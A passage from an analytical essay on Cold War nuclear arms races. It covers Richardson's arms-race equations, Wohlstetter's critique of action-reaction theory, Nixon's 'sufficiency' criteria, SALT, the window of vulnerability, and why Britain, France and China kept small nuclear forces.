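that is, when the two countries' restraint multiplied together exceeds their reactions multiplied together. One country that doesn't react at all is enough to prevent a runaway race, because r₁r₂ is then zero.

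Suppose both countries start by spending $4 billion a year, with a grievance of $2 billion a year. In the first case, reaction is 0.2 and restraint is 0.4 for both. The condition holds because 0.16 is greater than 0.04, and each country's spending settles at 2/(0.4 − 0.2), or $10 billion a year. In the second case, reaction is 0.4 and restraint is 0.2.

| Year | Reaction 0.2, restraint 0.4 | Reaction 0.4, restraint 0.2 |
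|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.0 billion | $4 billion |
| 5 | $7.8 billion | $28 billion |
| 10 | $9.2 billion | $93 billion |
| 20 | $9.9 billion | $754 billion |

Real governments would not follow the last column for long. Albert Wohlstetter made fun of a 1958 National Planning Association study that made a similar projection for missiles. It supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that this might drive the West to build half a million. He pointed out in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that so many missiles would have cost more than the American national product. In Richardson's terms, restraint rises as arms take money from everything else a government wants.

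### How sufficiency can feed a race

A country that only wants T of its weapons to survive an attack can still behave as Richardson described, because the force it needs, T + ky, grows with the rival's force y. Here k is again the number of its weapons that each of the rival's can destroy. If the country closes a fixed fraction of the gap between what it has and what it needs each year, the result is Richardson's equations, with T as the source of the grievance and k as the ratio of reaction to restraint. The stability condition is again that k must be less than one.

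The Nike-X memorandum shows how many more missiles the United States could need if a smaller share survived an attack. McNamara's worst case assumed multiple warheads on some SS-9 missiles and better accuracy for the SS-11s. The middle column gives his estimate of how many of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack. The last column gives the number of Minuteman missiles the United States would need for 400 to survive at the same rate.

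| Fiscal year | Minuteman surviving, of 1,000 | Minuteman needed for 400 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 710 | 560 |
| 1971 | 340 | 1,180 |
| 1972 | 205 | 1,950 |
| 1973 | 120 | 3,330 |
| 1974 | 90 | 4,440 |

The American goal is the same in every row. What changes is the Soviet threat, and most of this one was hypothetical.

The last column also assumes that the Soviet Union would add enough warheads to keep destroying the same share of a larger force. If it did not, and its attack still destroyed 910 silos in 1974, the United States would need only about 1,310 missiles. It would need the other 3,130 only because the Soviet Union had reacted to the American build-up.

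McNamara didn't propose to build thousands of silos. The light defence could raise the number of silos surviving in 1974 from 90 to 280, and Poseidon submarines did not depend on silos. A country can often protect its retaliatory force without threatening its rival's, which keeps the rival's k low. But McNamara also bought multiple warheads, which gave Soviet planners the same worry about their own silos.

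### Wohlstetter's objection

Many critics of American policy in the 1960s argued that the Pentagon regularly overestimated future Soviet forces, expanded American forces in response, and so provoked a real Soviet build-up. Wohlstetter tested the first step of this argument by comparing the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress, from 1962 on, with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. He preferred these forecasts to the intelligence estimates because they were precise and the secretaries had used them to justify their programmes. He left out short-term forecasts that mainly involved completing launchers already under construction.

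| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of forecast range too high | Top of range too high | Average middle forecast as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Total | 51 | 2 | 9 | – |

The errors look larger if one counts only launchers that the Soviet Union had not yet started at the time of the forecast. By that count, it added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as in the middle forecast, and about twice as many submarine missiles. In April 1965 McNamara told U.S. News that there was "no indication" the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as the American one. The Soviet Union had about 200 intercontinental missiles then and 570 two years later. The Nike-X memorandum has an example of the same error, in which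 American intelligence expected 200 to 250 SS-11s by mid-1968 in November 1965 and raised that to 320 to 400 a year later.

In a second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), Wohlstetter questioned whether there had been a race at all. He showed that the American budget for strategic forces, in constant 1974 dollars, had fallen from over $19 billion in the peak years around 1960 to $6.8 billion in 1974, or by about 8 percent a year from 1961. The equivalent megatonnage of the offensive force had fallen by nearly half since 1960. The number of offensive warheads had risen by about half, but their average yield had fallen by more than three-quarters. He thought people missed the decline because they argued about new weapons and ignored the retirement of old ones, including nearly 1,500 of the Air Force's medium bombers.

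Wohlstetter also denied that an overestimate has to lead to a build-up. McNamara expected a large Soviet response to a thick missile defence, so he decided not to build one. In the 1950s, Americans underestimated Soviet rockets and hydrogen bombs, and spent heavily on air defences that might have looked futile if they had estimated correctly. Wohlstetter wrote that the theory was just "a portentous tautology" if a "reaction" could include cutting a budget or leaving it alone.

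### What the critics said

Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms negotiator, answered Wohlstetter in an essay that the magazine's editors called "Apes on a Treadmill". Warnke believed that buying unnecessary weapons to gain bargaining strength would bring only "a comparable response from the other side". This restates the theory without addressing Wohlstetter's numbers. Krepon has a better reply. He argues that the two countries had different forces and timetables, so their responses came late and took different forms, and we shouldn't expect their budgets to rise together.

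Richardson's equations support Krepon here. If one country in the first case above starts at $20 billion and the other at $2 billion, the first country's spending initially falls at a rate of $5.6 billion a year, while the second's rises at $5.2 billion a year, mostly in response to the first. So the fall in American budgets while Soviet forces grew is good evidence against an endless spiral, but the Soviet Union may still have been reacting to the earlier American build-up.

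The 51 forecasts are also limited as evidence. They begin just after the missile gap, when Wohlstetter agreed that Washington had overestimated Soviet intercontinental missiles, though he pointed out that it had underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. They count launchers and bombers but not missile defences or multiple warheads, which worried McNamara most. His "greater-than-expected" threat included 5,200 Soviet interceptors by 1972. He never presented that as a forecast, but he bought weapons to counter it.

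Some later forecasts were too high. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the Russian arms analyst Pavel Podvig, some American forecasters in the 1970s projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. It had fewer than half that many. These overestimates are consistent with Wohlstetter's claim, which was only that Americans did not always overestimate.

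Colin Gray, a strategist on Wohlstetter's side, conceded more than Wohlstetter did. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) agreed that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thought the general belief in one was not unreasonable, because each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) has since revived Wohlstetter's case in a study that objects to using action-reaction arguments against new American weapons.

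### Soviet motives

In the 1960s American officials had to infer Soviet aims from satellite photographs and public statements. After 1991 former Soviet officers, officials and missile designers began to publish memoirs and give interviews, in which they described several motives for the Soviet build-up.

One Soviet aim was to catch up with the United States. The Soviet government approved the SS-11, which became its most numerous intercontinental missile, in March 1963, five months after the Cuban missile crisis. At the time of the crisis, the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. The timing suggests a reaction to American superiority, though not to any one American weapon. The National Security Archive concludes that neither country was willing to be inferior and that both sought an advantage.

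Another cause was pressure from the arms industry. In a 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull found that the defence industry had used its political influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces asked for, including some they did not want. Memoirs describe something similar in the late 1960s, when rival design bureaux fought over the next generation of missiles in what participants called a "little civil war". The leadership eventually deployed both the SS-17 and the SS-19, which did much the same job. This looks much like the rivalry between the American services, except that no Soviet counterpart to McNamara was trying to set a ceiling.

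Podvig used papers kept by Vitalii Katayev, who had worked on arms policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers indicate that Soviet missiles in the 1970s were less accurate than American intelligence believed, and so less able to destroy Minuteman silos. That counts against the idea that the Soviet Union was close to being able to disarm the United States, though some in Moscow may still have wanted to. Interviews and memoirs may be biased, since retired generals had an obvious reason to blame the factories. Few of the Soviet leadership's own records on these decisions are open.

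### Which episodes fit

The American response to Soviet missile defence fits McNamara's theory best. The documents name the Soviet programme as the reason for the new weapons, and decoys and multiple warheads are sensible ways to get past a defence. The theory is weaker at explaining why the response was so large, or why the United States kept the extra warheads after the 1972 ABM Treaty limited missile defences on both sides. The decision against a thick American defence also fits, since McNamara held back because he expected a Soviet reaction.

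The Minuteman build-up of the early 1960s fits this pattern less well. Fear of Soviet missiles helped to start it, but the programme continued after American intelligence knew, by late 1961, that the missile gap did not exist. In December 1962 McNamara privately told Kennedy that he recommended they "take that requirement and double it and buy it", because he could not risk having too few. Such caution could have driven a build-up even with little Soviet action, and the Air Force was asking for far more. American politics also contributed more to Sentinel than Soviet missiles did.

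The Soviet build-up seems to have begun as a reaction to the American one and continued for other reasons. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, but the Soviet Union passed the American total of land-based missiles around 1970 and kept building. A government that wanted only to retaliate had little need for so many missiles, but one that wanted an advantage, or could not control its missile industry, might well have kept building. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, complained that the Soviets built up when the United States did and also "when we slow down". This is roughly what one would expect if Soviet leaders were no longer responding much to American numbers, in which case American restraint alone could not have stopped them.

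## Why did the sufficiency declared in 1969 not hold?

Richard Nixon campaigned in 1968 on a promise of nuclear superiority. A week after taking office, Nixon (1969), in *The President's News Conference*, said that "sufficiency" was a better term than either "superiority" or "parity". He credited the word to his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. Nixon said that claiming superiority might spur the Soviet Union to arm faster, and that parity did not guarantee peace because wars usually happen when each side thinks it can win. But he also said that sufficiency would meet his own guideline for superiority, so people who wanted either sufficiency or superiority could believe that he agreed with them.

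The new word also suited the coming Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. Michael Krepon points out in *Sufficiency* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) that Moscow would never have accepted American superiority as a basis for negotiation, while sceptics in Washington would have been furious if the president had openly given it up. Asked what sufficiency meant, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard said it was useful in speeches but otherwise "doesn't mean a God-damned thing".

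Packard was a little unfair, because Nixon was also responding to a real change in the balance. Military planners estimated at a briefing on 12 February 1969 that 58 to 87 percent of the Soviet population would survive a nuclear exchange, but only 31 to 64 percent of Americans, mainly because Soviet missiles carried more megatons and Americans lived closer together (Poole 2013, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972*). Nixon called this an "astounding change" since the Cuban missile crisis. A staff paper that spring concluded that the United States could not expect to regain a marked superiority, because the Soviet Union would not give up what it had worked so hard to gain. It also warned that cutting American forces unilaterally would make allies doubt American resolve.

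### The four criteria

On 24 June 1969 Nixon defined sufficiency for planning purposes in National Security Decision Memorandum 16, the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969). The memorandum set four criteria for attacks on the United States itself. The table also lists a fifth, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed and Nixon left out.

| Criterion | Kind of goal |
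|---|---|
| 1. High confidence in a second strike that can deter an all-out surprise attack | Threshold |
| 2. No Soviet incentive to strike first in a crisis | Threshold |
| 3. No Soviet ability to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than the Soviet Union would suffer | Relative |
| 4. Defences that keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low | Threshold |
| Left out: "relatively favorable outcomes if deterrence fails" | Relative |

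The first criterion is close to McNamara's assured destruction without the percentages. Both countries can meet the second at the same time if neither would gain by firing first, although a cautious planner may never feel sure of it. The fourth depends mostly on China and on accidents.

The third criterion, which is close to the rule Harold Brown had urged on McNamara in 1967, was that American losses should not exceed Soviet losses by a significant amount. This is a milder goal than superiority, because both countries can meet it as long as the difference between their losses is not significant. But nobody said how large a difference would be significant. According to the February briefing, 36 to 69 percent of Americans and 13 to 42 percent of Soviet citizens would die in a nuclear war, so the United States may not have met the criterion even when Nixon approved it.

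The United States had few ways to close that gap. Aiming more weapons at Soviet cities would have added little, since the largest were already targeted. A thick missile defence could have saved Americans, but Nixon had limited himself to defence against small attacks. The remaining option was counterforce, destroying Soviet missiles before launch. A president who took the third criterion seriously therefore had a reason to keep adding accurate warheads.

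The Joint Chiefs wanted a fifth criterion, which would have required the United States to come out of a nuclear war better off than the Soviet Union. Laird's civilian staff objected that the country could not achieve this. Poole thinks the proposal failed because superiority was not a realistic basis for arms talks. The Chiefs proposed it again in nearly every planning cycle for the next three years, and in 1971 they won agreement that war plans could include measures to limit damage, provided the United States bought no new forces for that purpose.

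Nixon had doubts too. Six days before he signed the memorandum, he said at a meeting that the four criteria "add up to massive retaliation, don't they? This isn't adequate." Two weeks after signing it, in the National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Capabilities* (1969), he ordered a study of how American forces could deter and answer attacks that were less than all-out.

In February 1971 Nixon gave Congress a broader definition, in *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*. Militarily, sufficiency meant being able to inflict enough damage to deter an attack. Politically, it meant having enough forces to keep the United States and its allies from being coerced. Nixon refused to plan solely on a "finite" capacity to kill people, and added that American forces should not appear designed for a disarming attack. Small numerical advantages had little military relevance, he wrote, and seeking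 large ones would start a pointless race. No obvious force size meets the political half of this definition, because whether allies feel protected depends on what they and the Soviet leaders believe about the balance.

Poole notes that Nixon continued the Johnson administration's force programmes without significant change and left the war plan basically the same. Poole infers from this that the strategy cannot have been very different.

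### What the 1972 agreements capped

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze missile launchers for five years at roughly the numbers each country had or was building.

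| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Missile-defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Bombers | no limit | no limit |
| Warheads per missile | no limit | no limit |
| Accuracy | no limit | no limit |

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, as McNamara had hoped to do at Glassboro. This made a threshold goal easier to meet, because each country could be fairly sure that most of its surviving warheads would arrive. SALT I stopped the Soviet lead in launchers from growing, and it did not disrupt American plans, since the United States was not adding any. But it left both countries free to put more and better warheads on the launchers they had.

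American officials had considered closing this gap. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, from 18 June 1969, record a discussion of banning MIRVs, the multiple warheads the United States was then testing. Nixon asked why they mattered: "Forget payload; enough is enough." General Earle Wheeler, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that they would let the United States hit more targets, and that the warheads on Minuteman III could be quite accurate. Packard thought a ban would not be in the country's interest, for the same reason. Towards the end of the meeting, Nixon said that "first strike, counterforce can be an asset."

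Nixon told Congress in 1971 that American MIRVs lacked the numbers, accuracy and yield to threaten Soviet land-based missiles. That was a fair description of the small warheads on Poseidon. But the government had kept open an option that would undermine sufficiency once accuracy improved, and the Soviet Union could do more with the same technology because its missiles were larger.

### Equal numbers

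Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, thought SALT I had conceded too much. When Congress approved the agreement, it added his amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. In Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, Krepon describes the amendment as a rebuke that the White House had to accept, because opposing it and losing badly would have been more humiliating.

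Jackson demanded equality, a relative goal with a margin of zero. Equality could end an arms race if both countries agreed on what to count, but they had good reasons to disagree because each led on different measures. The United States had more warheads and bombers, while the Soviet Union had more missiles and greater throw-weight, the total weight of warheads and related equipment that its missiles could lift.

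Jackson had a reasonable argument for worrying about the Soviet advantages in particular. The American lead in MIRVs depended on technology that the Soviet Union would eventually master. Once it did, its larger missiles could carry more warheads, and a ceiling that had looked balanced in 1972 would favour Moscow.

Kissinger (1982), in *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs, describes how hard it was to trade one advantage for another. In March 1974 Brezhnev seemed willing to accept an American lead in missiles with multiple warheads in exchange for keeping a Soviet lead in total launchers and bombers. He offered 1,100 such missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger asked for a larger lead, and Brezhnev refused. The Soviet Union later built more than 1,000 of these missiles. Kissinger blames Jackson and the Watergate scandal for much of the failure,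 but he was defending his own record, and he admits he could not explain all Soviet behaviour.

That summer in Moscow Kissinger lost patience with his critics. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked reporters. "What do you do with it?" In November, Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The equal limits met Jackson's test for launchers, but he and others still objected to the Soviet advantage in throw-weight.

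Kissinger later retracted his question, blaming it on fatigue and exasperation. He now thought that if the United States dropped out of the competition, some future Soviet leadership might find a use for superiority. Krepon says, less charitably, that Kissinger changed his position to suit the mood of the time. Yet in the 1982 extract Kissinger still wrote that an all-out exchange would risk "life as we know it", and that conservatives who spoke of regaining superiority soon backed away because of the cost and the technical obstacles. His main conclusion was that parity had made the American nuclear threat less believable, so the West needed stronger conventional forces.

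### Limited options

The Nixon administration responded to that loss of credibility with a new plan for using nuclear weapons. In February 1973 Nixon asked John Foster, a Pentagon research chief, to lead a review. In *Back to the Future*, a sympathetic history, Payne and Costlow (2023) report that Foster's panel found the smallest option in the existing war plan used 2,500 warheads. A president facing a small Soviet attack, or the invasion of an ally, could not use nuclear weapons without starting an enormous war.

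Nixon adopted most of the panel's ideas in National Security Decision Memorandum 242, in January 1974. Planners were to prepare options that used only a few weapons. If deterrence failed, American forces would first try to keep the war from growing. They would spare some targets, including the Soviet leadership at first, so that somebody could still order a halt. If that failed, they would attack whatever the Soviet state needed to recover its power after the war.

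Supporters of limited strikes had a strong case. Payne and Costlow recount a 1970 meeting at which General Andrew Goodpaster, the American commander in Europe, assured Nixon that the United States could certainly destroy the Soviet Union. Nixon asked, "But what about the risks we would take if we do that?" The allies had been asking much the same question since the 1950s, and assured destruction left it unanswered. A small strike was also easier to justify under the laws of war than destroying cities.

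Limited options did not require a larger force. A president can fire ten weapons from an arsenal of 500 if he can communicate with the crews and they can aim at something other than a city. But limited options did create a demand for accuracy and better command systems, and enough accurate warheads could also threaten silos. Payne and Costlow credit the panel with helping to move the country away from buying weapons by McNamara's measure. Moving away from that measure also removed the ceiling that McNamara had used against the Air Force.

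### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, allowed panels of outside experts who were critical of the official estimates to write their own, using the same evidence as the government's analysts. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and studied Soviet aims. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and did not think in terms of sufficiency at all.

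The panel accused American analysts of "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought as they did. The Joint Chiefs had made the same complaint in 1969. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), a Hudson Institute paper for the Pentagon, had made it too, observing that Soviet military writing contained nothing like McNamara's doctrine. The intelligence record partly supported this criticism. In 1963 analysts had seen no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, but in 1968 they reported that it had reached parity.

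Team B was much weaker on particular weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the real number. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. If analysts reason this way, no level of Soviet forces can count as evidence of modest aims. The exercise probably changed American perceptions of the Soviet Union more than it improved knowledge of it.

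### The window of vulnerability

Around the same time, Paul Nitze and other critics of SALT argued that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy nearly all American land-based missiles with only part of its own force. They called this danger a "window of vulnerability" because they expected it to last until new American weapons arrived in the later 1980s.

The United States had 1,000 Minuteman silos. The Soviet Union had 308 silos for the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9, and each missile could carry ten warheads, or 3,080 in all. Aiming two warheads at each Minuteman silo would use 2,000 and leave 1,080, plus those on other Soviet missiles.

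The result then depends on accuracy. In the Pentagon's 1964 formula, a silo survives one working warhead with probability 0.5^(L²/CEP²). Suppose that L, the distance at which the explosion destroys the silo, is 300 metres, a plausible figure for a half-megaton warhead against a well-protected silo, and that each warhead has an 80 percent chance of working. The chance that a silo survives two independent warheads is then

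(1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^(L²/CEP²)))².

| Soviet accuracy (CEP) | Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Silos surviving, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 79% | 136 |
| 250 metres | 63% | 245 |
| 300 metres | 50% | 360 |
| 400 metres | 32% | 550 |

In the first row, almost none of the Minuteman force survives, while in the last row more than half does. An error of 200 metres in an intelligence estimate was enough to open or close the "window of vulnerability", and nobody had fired the missiles being estimated over the route they would take in a war.

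Nitze's case did not depend on Soviet leaders launching the attack. After losing most of its land missiles, the United States would have been left with bombers that took hours to arrive and submarine missiles too inaccurate to destroy silos. The president could have attacked Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would still have had plenty of warheads for American ones, so he might have preferred to give in. If both governments understood this, the Soviet Union would have had the advantage in a crisis before anyone fired. Boylan and colleagues had already argued that a Soviet leader might gain from a visible imbalance even if he privately doubted that he could win a war.

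Yet the window of vulnerability never threatened assured destruction. The United States had 31 Poseidon submarines with about 160 warheads each. With 60 percent of them at sea, nearly 3,000 warheads would have survived a Soviet attack. Before allowing for failures, these 40-kiloton warheads come to about 350 equivalent megatons, close to McNamara's 400. Bombers that took off on warning would have added more. The United States stood to lose the ability to answer an attack on its silos with an attack on Soviet silos. That loss was serious only for someone who had already adopted a relative goal or thought that Soviet leaders had.

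The attack would also have seemed much less limited to the people living through it. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that an attack on American silos would kill between 2 and 20 million people, largely through fallout. A Soviet leader would have had to bet that the president would not launch his missiles in the half hour before the warheads arrived, and would not retaliate after these deaths.

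Later evidence weakened the case further. In the mid-1980s, American intelligence lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, another Soviet missile with multiple warheads. That revision, like the evidence in the Katayev papers that Podvig used, supports the lower rows of the table. Later versions of the SS-18 were more accurate, so the danger to the silos may have been real but predicted too early. It came from the combination of accuracy and multiple warheads, which SALT I had not limited.

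### From PD-59 to superiority

President Jimmy Carter hoped for deep cuts when he took office in 1977, but by 1980 he had approved the MX, a land-based missile with ten accurate warheads, and signed Presidential Directive 59. The directive, dated 25 July 1980, called for forces and plans that would leave Soviet leaders unable to see any outcome of a nuclear war as a victory. It put more weight on attacking Soviet leaders, their means of control and their military forces. Carter's Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, had pressed a similar view on McNamara.

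Both countries can still meet the goal of denying the other victory. But to know whether he has met it, a planner must estimate what a Soviet leader would count as victory and how the two countries would compare after a hypothetical war. Given Team B's influence, those estimates were likely to be pessimistic.

The Republican platform of 1980 dropped this qualification. It promised to close the gap with the Soviet Union and ultimately reach "the position of military superiority that the American people demand". The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had made it easier to believe the worst about Soviet aims, and Carter had asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, the treaty that grew out of the Vladivostok terms. Domestic politics mattered at least as much as any military change. The number of Soviet silos had not grown since 1972, and Republicans wanted a sharp contrast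 with a president whom many voters considered weak.

Ronald Reagan's strategic programme, announced in October 1981, included 100 MX missiles, 100 B-1 bombers, a more accurate submarine missile called Trident II, and better command systems. Payne and Costlow note that Reagan also issued a nuclear directive that month, which its drafters presented as an extension of Nixon's 1974 policy. A Pentagon planning paper that leaked in 1982 went further, requiring American forces to prevail in a long nuclear war and end it on terms favourable to the United States. The Joint Chiefs had asked for much the same thing in 1969. Even so, Reagan's programme mostly sought better weapons rather than more of them, and the total American stockpile shrank slightly between 1980 and 1985.

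Reagan responded to the window of vulnerability with surprisingly little urgency. Carter had planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters to hide them from Soviet planners. Reagan cancelled the shelters, which were expensive and were unpopular in the western states that would have hosted them, and proposed putting the first missiles in existing silos. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, endorsed putting MX in Minuteman silos. It reasoned that the Soviet Union could not surprise the bombers and the land missiles at once, so the weakness of one force mattered less than critics had claimed.

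This choice makes it hard to believe that the administration feared an attack on the silos as much as the campaign had suggested. A Minuteman silo held 2.1 warheads on average, so at a Soviet accuracy of 250 metres, each attacking warhead would destroy about 0.8 American ones. Against silos holding ten-warhead MX missiles, it would destroy about 3.8. The MX was both a powerful counterforce weapon and a much more tempting target, so it gave both countries a stronger reason to fire first in a crisis, contrary to Nixon's second criterion. Congress limited the deployment to 50 missiles.

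## Which nuclear powers stopped at a small force, and why?

Britain, France and China tested their first nuclear weapons in 1952, 1960 and 1964, and none of them had more than about 550 warheads during the Cold War. All three had reason to fear the Soviet Union but accepted having far fewer warheads than it did.

### Britain and the Moscow criterion

From the 1960s, British planners usually treated the ability to destroy Moscow as the threshold their nuclear force had to meet if Britain had to retaliate alone. RUSI's *Britain's Deterrent and the 'Moscow Criterion'* describes this as the dominant benchmark in policy circles in the 1960s and 1970s, although governments never officially defined what a "minimum" deterrent required.

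Britain bought Polaris missiles from the United States and built four submarines to carry them, but it could count on having only one at sea. That submarine carried 16 missiles with three warheads each, 48 in all. These would have been ample against an undefended city, but the Soviet Union was putting 64 interceptors around Moscow. British planners, unlike the Americans, could not saturate that defence with warheads.

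The 1972 ABM Treaty helped them because it limited the number of interceptors at Moscow to 100. *The Bomber Will Not Always Get Through* (2025), a post on a British defence blog, describes a 1975 paper that used this limit to estimate how many British warheads would get through. The paper compared the existing Polaris missiles with Chevaline, an upgrade that hid the warheads among decoys. If the defence cannot tell W warheads from D decoys, and each of its I interceptors destroys one object, the expected number of warheads that arrive is

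W × (1 − I/(W + D)).

Britain could keep its nuclear force small partly because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had not signed, limited the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors. A British submarine carried 32 warheads on its Chevaline missiles, two per missile. If it also released 288 decoys, and each interceptor destroyed one object at random, about 22 warheads would get past 100 interceptors. Without decoys, none would. Against the 4,000 interceptors that McNamara worried the Soviet Union might build, no warheads would get through even with decoys.

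Some ministers doubted that the force had to threaten Moscow. According to *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a report by the anti-nuclear campaign group Scottish CND, Foreign Secretary David Owen argued in 1977 that Britain did not need to be able to destroy the city. Chancellor Denis Healey had doubts about spending more on Chevaline. That October they agreed with Prime Minister James Callaghan and defence minister Fred Mulley to study whether the Moscow criterion was valid. Britain finished Chevaline anyway. Owen had a good case, since losing Leningrad and several other cities would also have been a catastrophe for Soviet leaders. The criterion was a judgement, like McNamara's 25 percent, but it led to a much smaller force.

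### France and strict sufficiency

French strategists started from what an attacker could gain. Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general, argued around 1960 that a weak country could deter a strong one by threatening to do more damage than its conquest was worth. If V is the value of conquering France, L the damage France could do in return, and p the probability that it would retaliate and succeed, the attack doesn't pay when

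pL > V.

The Soviet Union stood to gain less from defeating France than from defeating the United States, so France could deter it by threatening less damage (L). The French called this the deterrence of the strong by the weak, and called their rule for sizing the force "strict sufficiency".

The weak point of the argument is p, the chance that France would retaliate. A French president who fired at Soviet cities could expect the Soviet Union to destroy France, so Soviet leaders might have doubted that he would fire. President Charles de Gaulle answered that they would doubt an American president even more, because he would be risking his own country for someone else's. From the early 1970s, France also kept some of its missiles on submarines, where they were harder to destroy in a first strike.

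French governments never said exactly what they would use their nuclear weapons to protect. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, notes that France had already accepted in its 1972 defence White Paper that events outside its territory could affect its vital interests. That left room for extended deterrence.

The rule did not fix a number. France had about 540 warheads in the early 1990s and fewer than 300 by the end of the 2000s, after scrapping its land-based missiles, and officials described both forces as sufficient. King's College London's *The UK nuclear warhead stockpile* reports that the 1998 defence review left Britain with less than half the weapons it had in the 1970s and about a quarter of their explosive power. Moscow had not become easier to destroy, so the cuts suggest that the earlier forces had included a large margin,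 or that ministers had become less cautious.

### China and assured retaliation

China kept the smallest force of the three and left it the most exposed to attack. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) attributes this mainly to the beliefs of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. Both thought nuclear weapons were useful for deterring nuclear attack and resisting blackmail, but not for fighting. They also thought a few surviving weapons would deter even a superpower.

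Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that "to have a few is just fine". In 1978 Deng told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack. This is a threshold goal, but neither leader said how many weapons had to survive or how much damage they had to do.

Fravel and Medeiros call China's policy assured retaliation and distinguish it from minimum deterrence. China had not committed to a particular number of weapons, and Chinese military texts included enemy forces among the targets for retaliation, which was meant to shock the enemy into ending the war.

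China's force fell well short of what Wohlstetter would have called secure. Crews stored most of the missiles in caves and had to roll them out, raise them and fuel them before launch. China had no missile that could reach Moscow or Washington until the early 1980s, and reportedly had only four such missiles in the early 1990s. Its one missile submarine did not go on patrol before a refit in the mid-1990s.

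China relied instead on secrecy about how many missiles it had and where they were. Suppose an attacker knows of 20 missiles and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, and the attacker still can't rule out a twenty-first. A government that cared about losing even one city would have good reason not to attack.

| Year | Chinese warheads (estimates) |
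|---|---|
| 1974 | about 75 |
| 1985 | up to 151 |
| 2008 | about 120 |
| 2020 | 200 to 320 |
| 2026 | about 620 |

Fravel and Medeiros cite the first three figures. Other estimates for the mid-1980s to 2010 are higher, at around 240, but just as flat. The 2020 range runs from the Pentagon's estimate to that of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which also made the 2026 estimate.

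### Testing the explanations

Cost does not fully explain why these countries kept their forces small. It was part of the reason in Britain, where the cost of Chevaline alone made ministers hesitate. But Britain and France cut their forces after the Cold War, when they were richer than before.

Fravel and Medeiros test the explanation for China more carefully. China spent between 14 and 26 percent of its government budget on defence from 1967 to 1982, enough to have built many more of the medium- and intermediate-range missiles it had already developed. It also developed a neutron bomb, a weapon suited to stopping Soviet tanks, but did not deploy it. The best evidence comes from after the mid-1990s, when the defence budget grew quickly and China went from a few hundred conventional short- and medium-range missiles to as many as 1,500, while its nuclear force grew slowly.

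The argument is less convincing for the earlier decades. Additional missiles of the types China already had would have reached only the Soviet Far East and American bases in Asia. China most needed solid-fuelled missiles and working submarines, which money alone could not buy quickly. Poverty and backward technology probably explain the early force's vulnerability better than its small size.

A powerful ally made it easier for Britain to stop at a small force. British weapons were part of NATO's plans, which listed more than 18,500 targets during the Cold War, according to SIPRI. Britain could limit its national plan to Moscow because the United States would attack most of the other targets. The alliance also made the force cheaper. *Britain's Strategic Nuclear Force*, a 1980 government paper, notes that the United States had supplied the Polaris missiles, spares and maintenance support,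 and announces a similar deal for their successor, Trident. France left NATO's military command in 1966 but still had American troops between it and the Soviet army. China had no such protection. It had fallen out with the Soviet Union by the early 1960s, and in 1969 it faced overt threats against its nuclear facilities. China still stopped at a small force, so a powerful ally can't be necessary for doing so.

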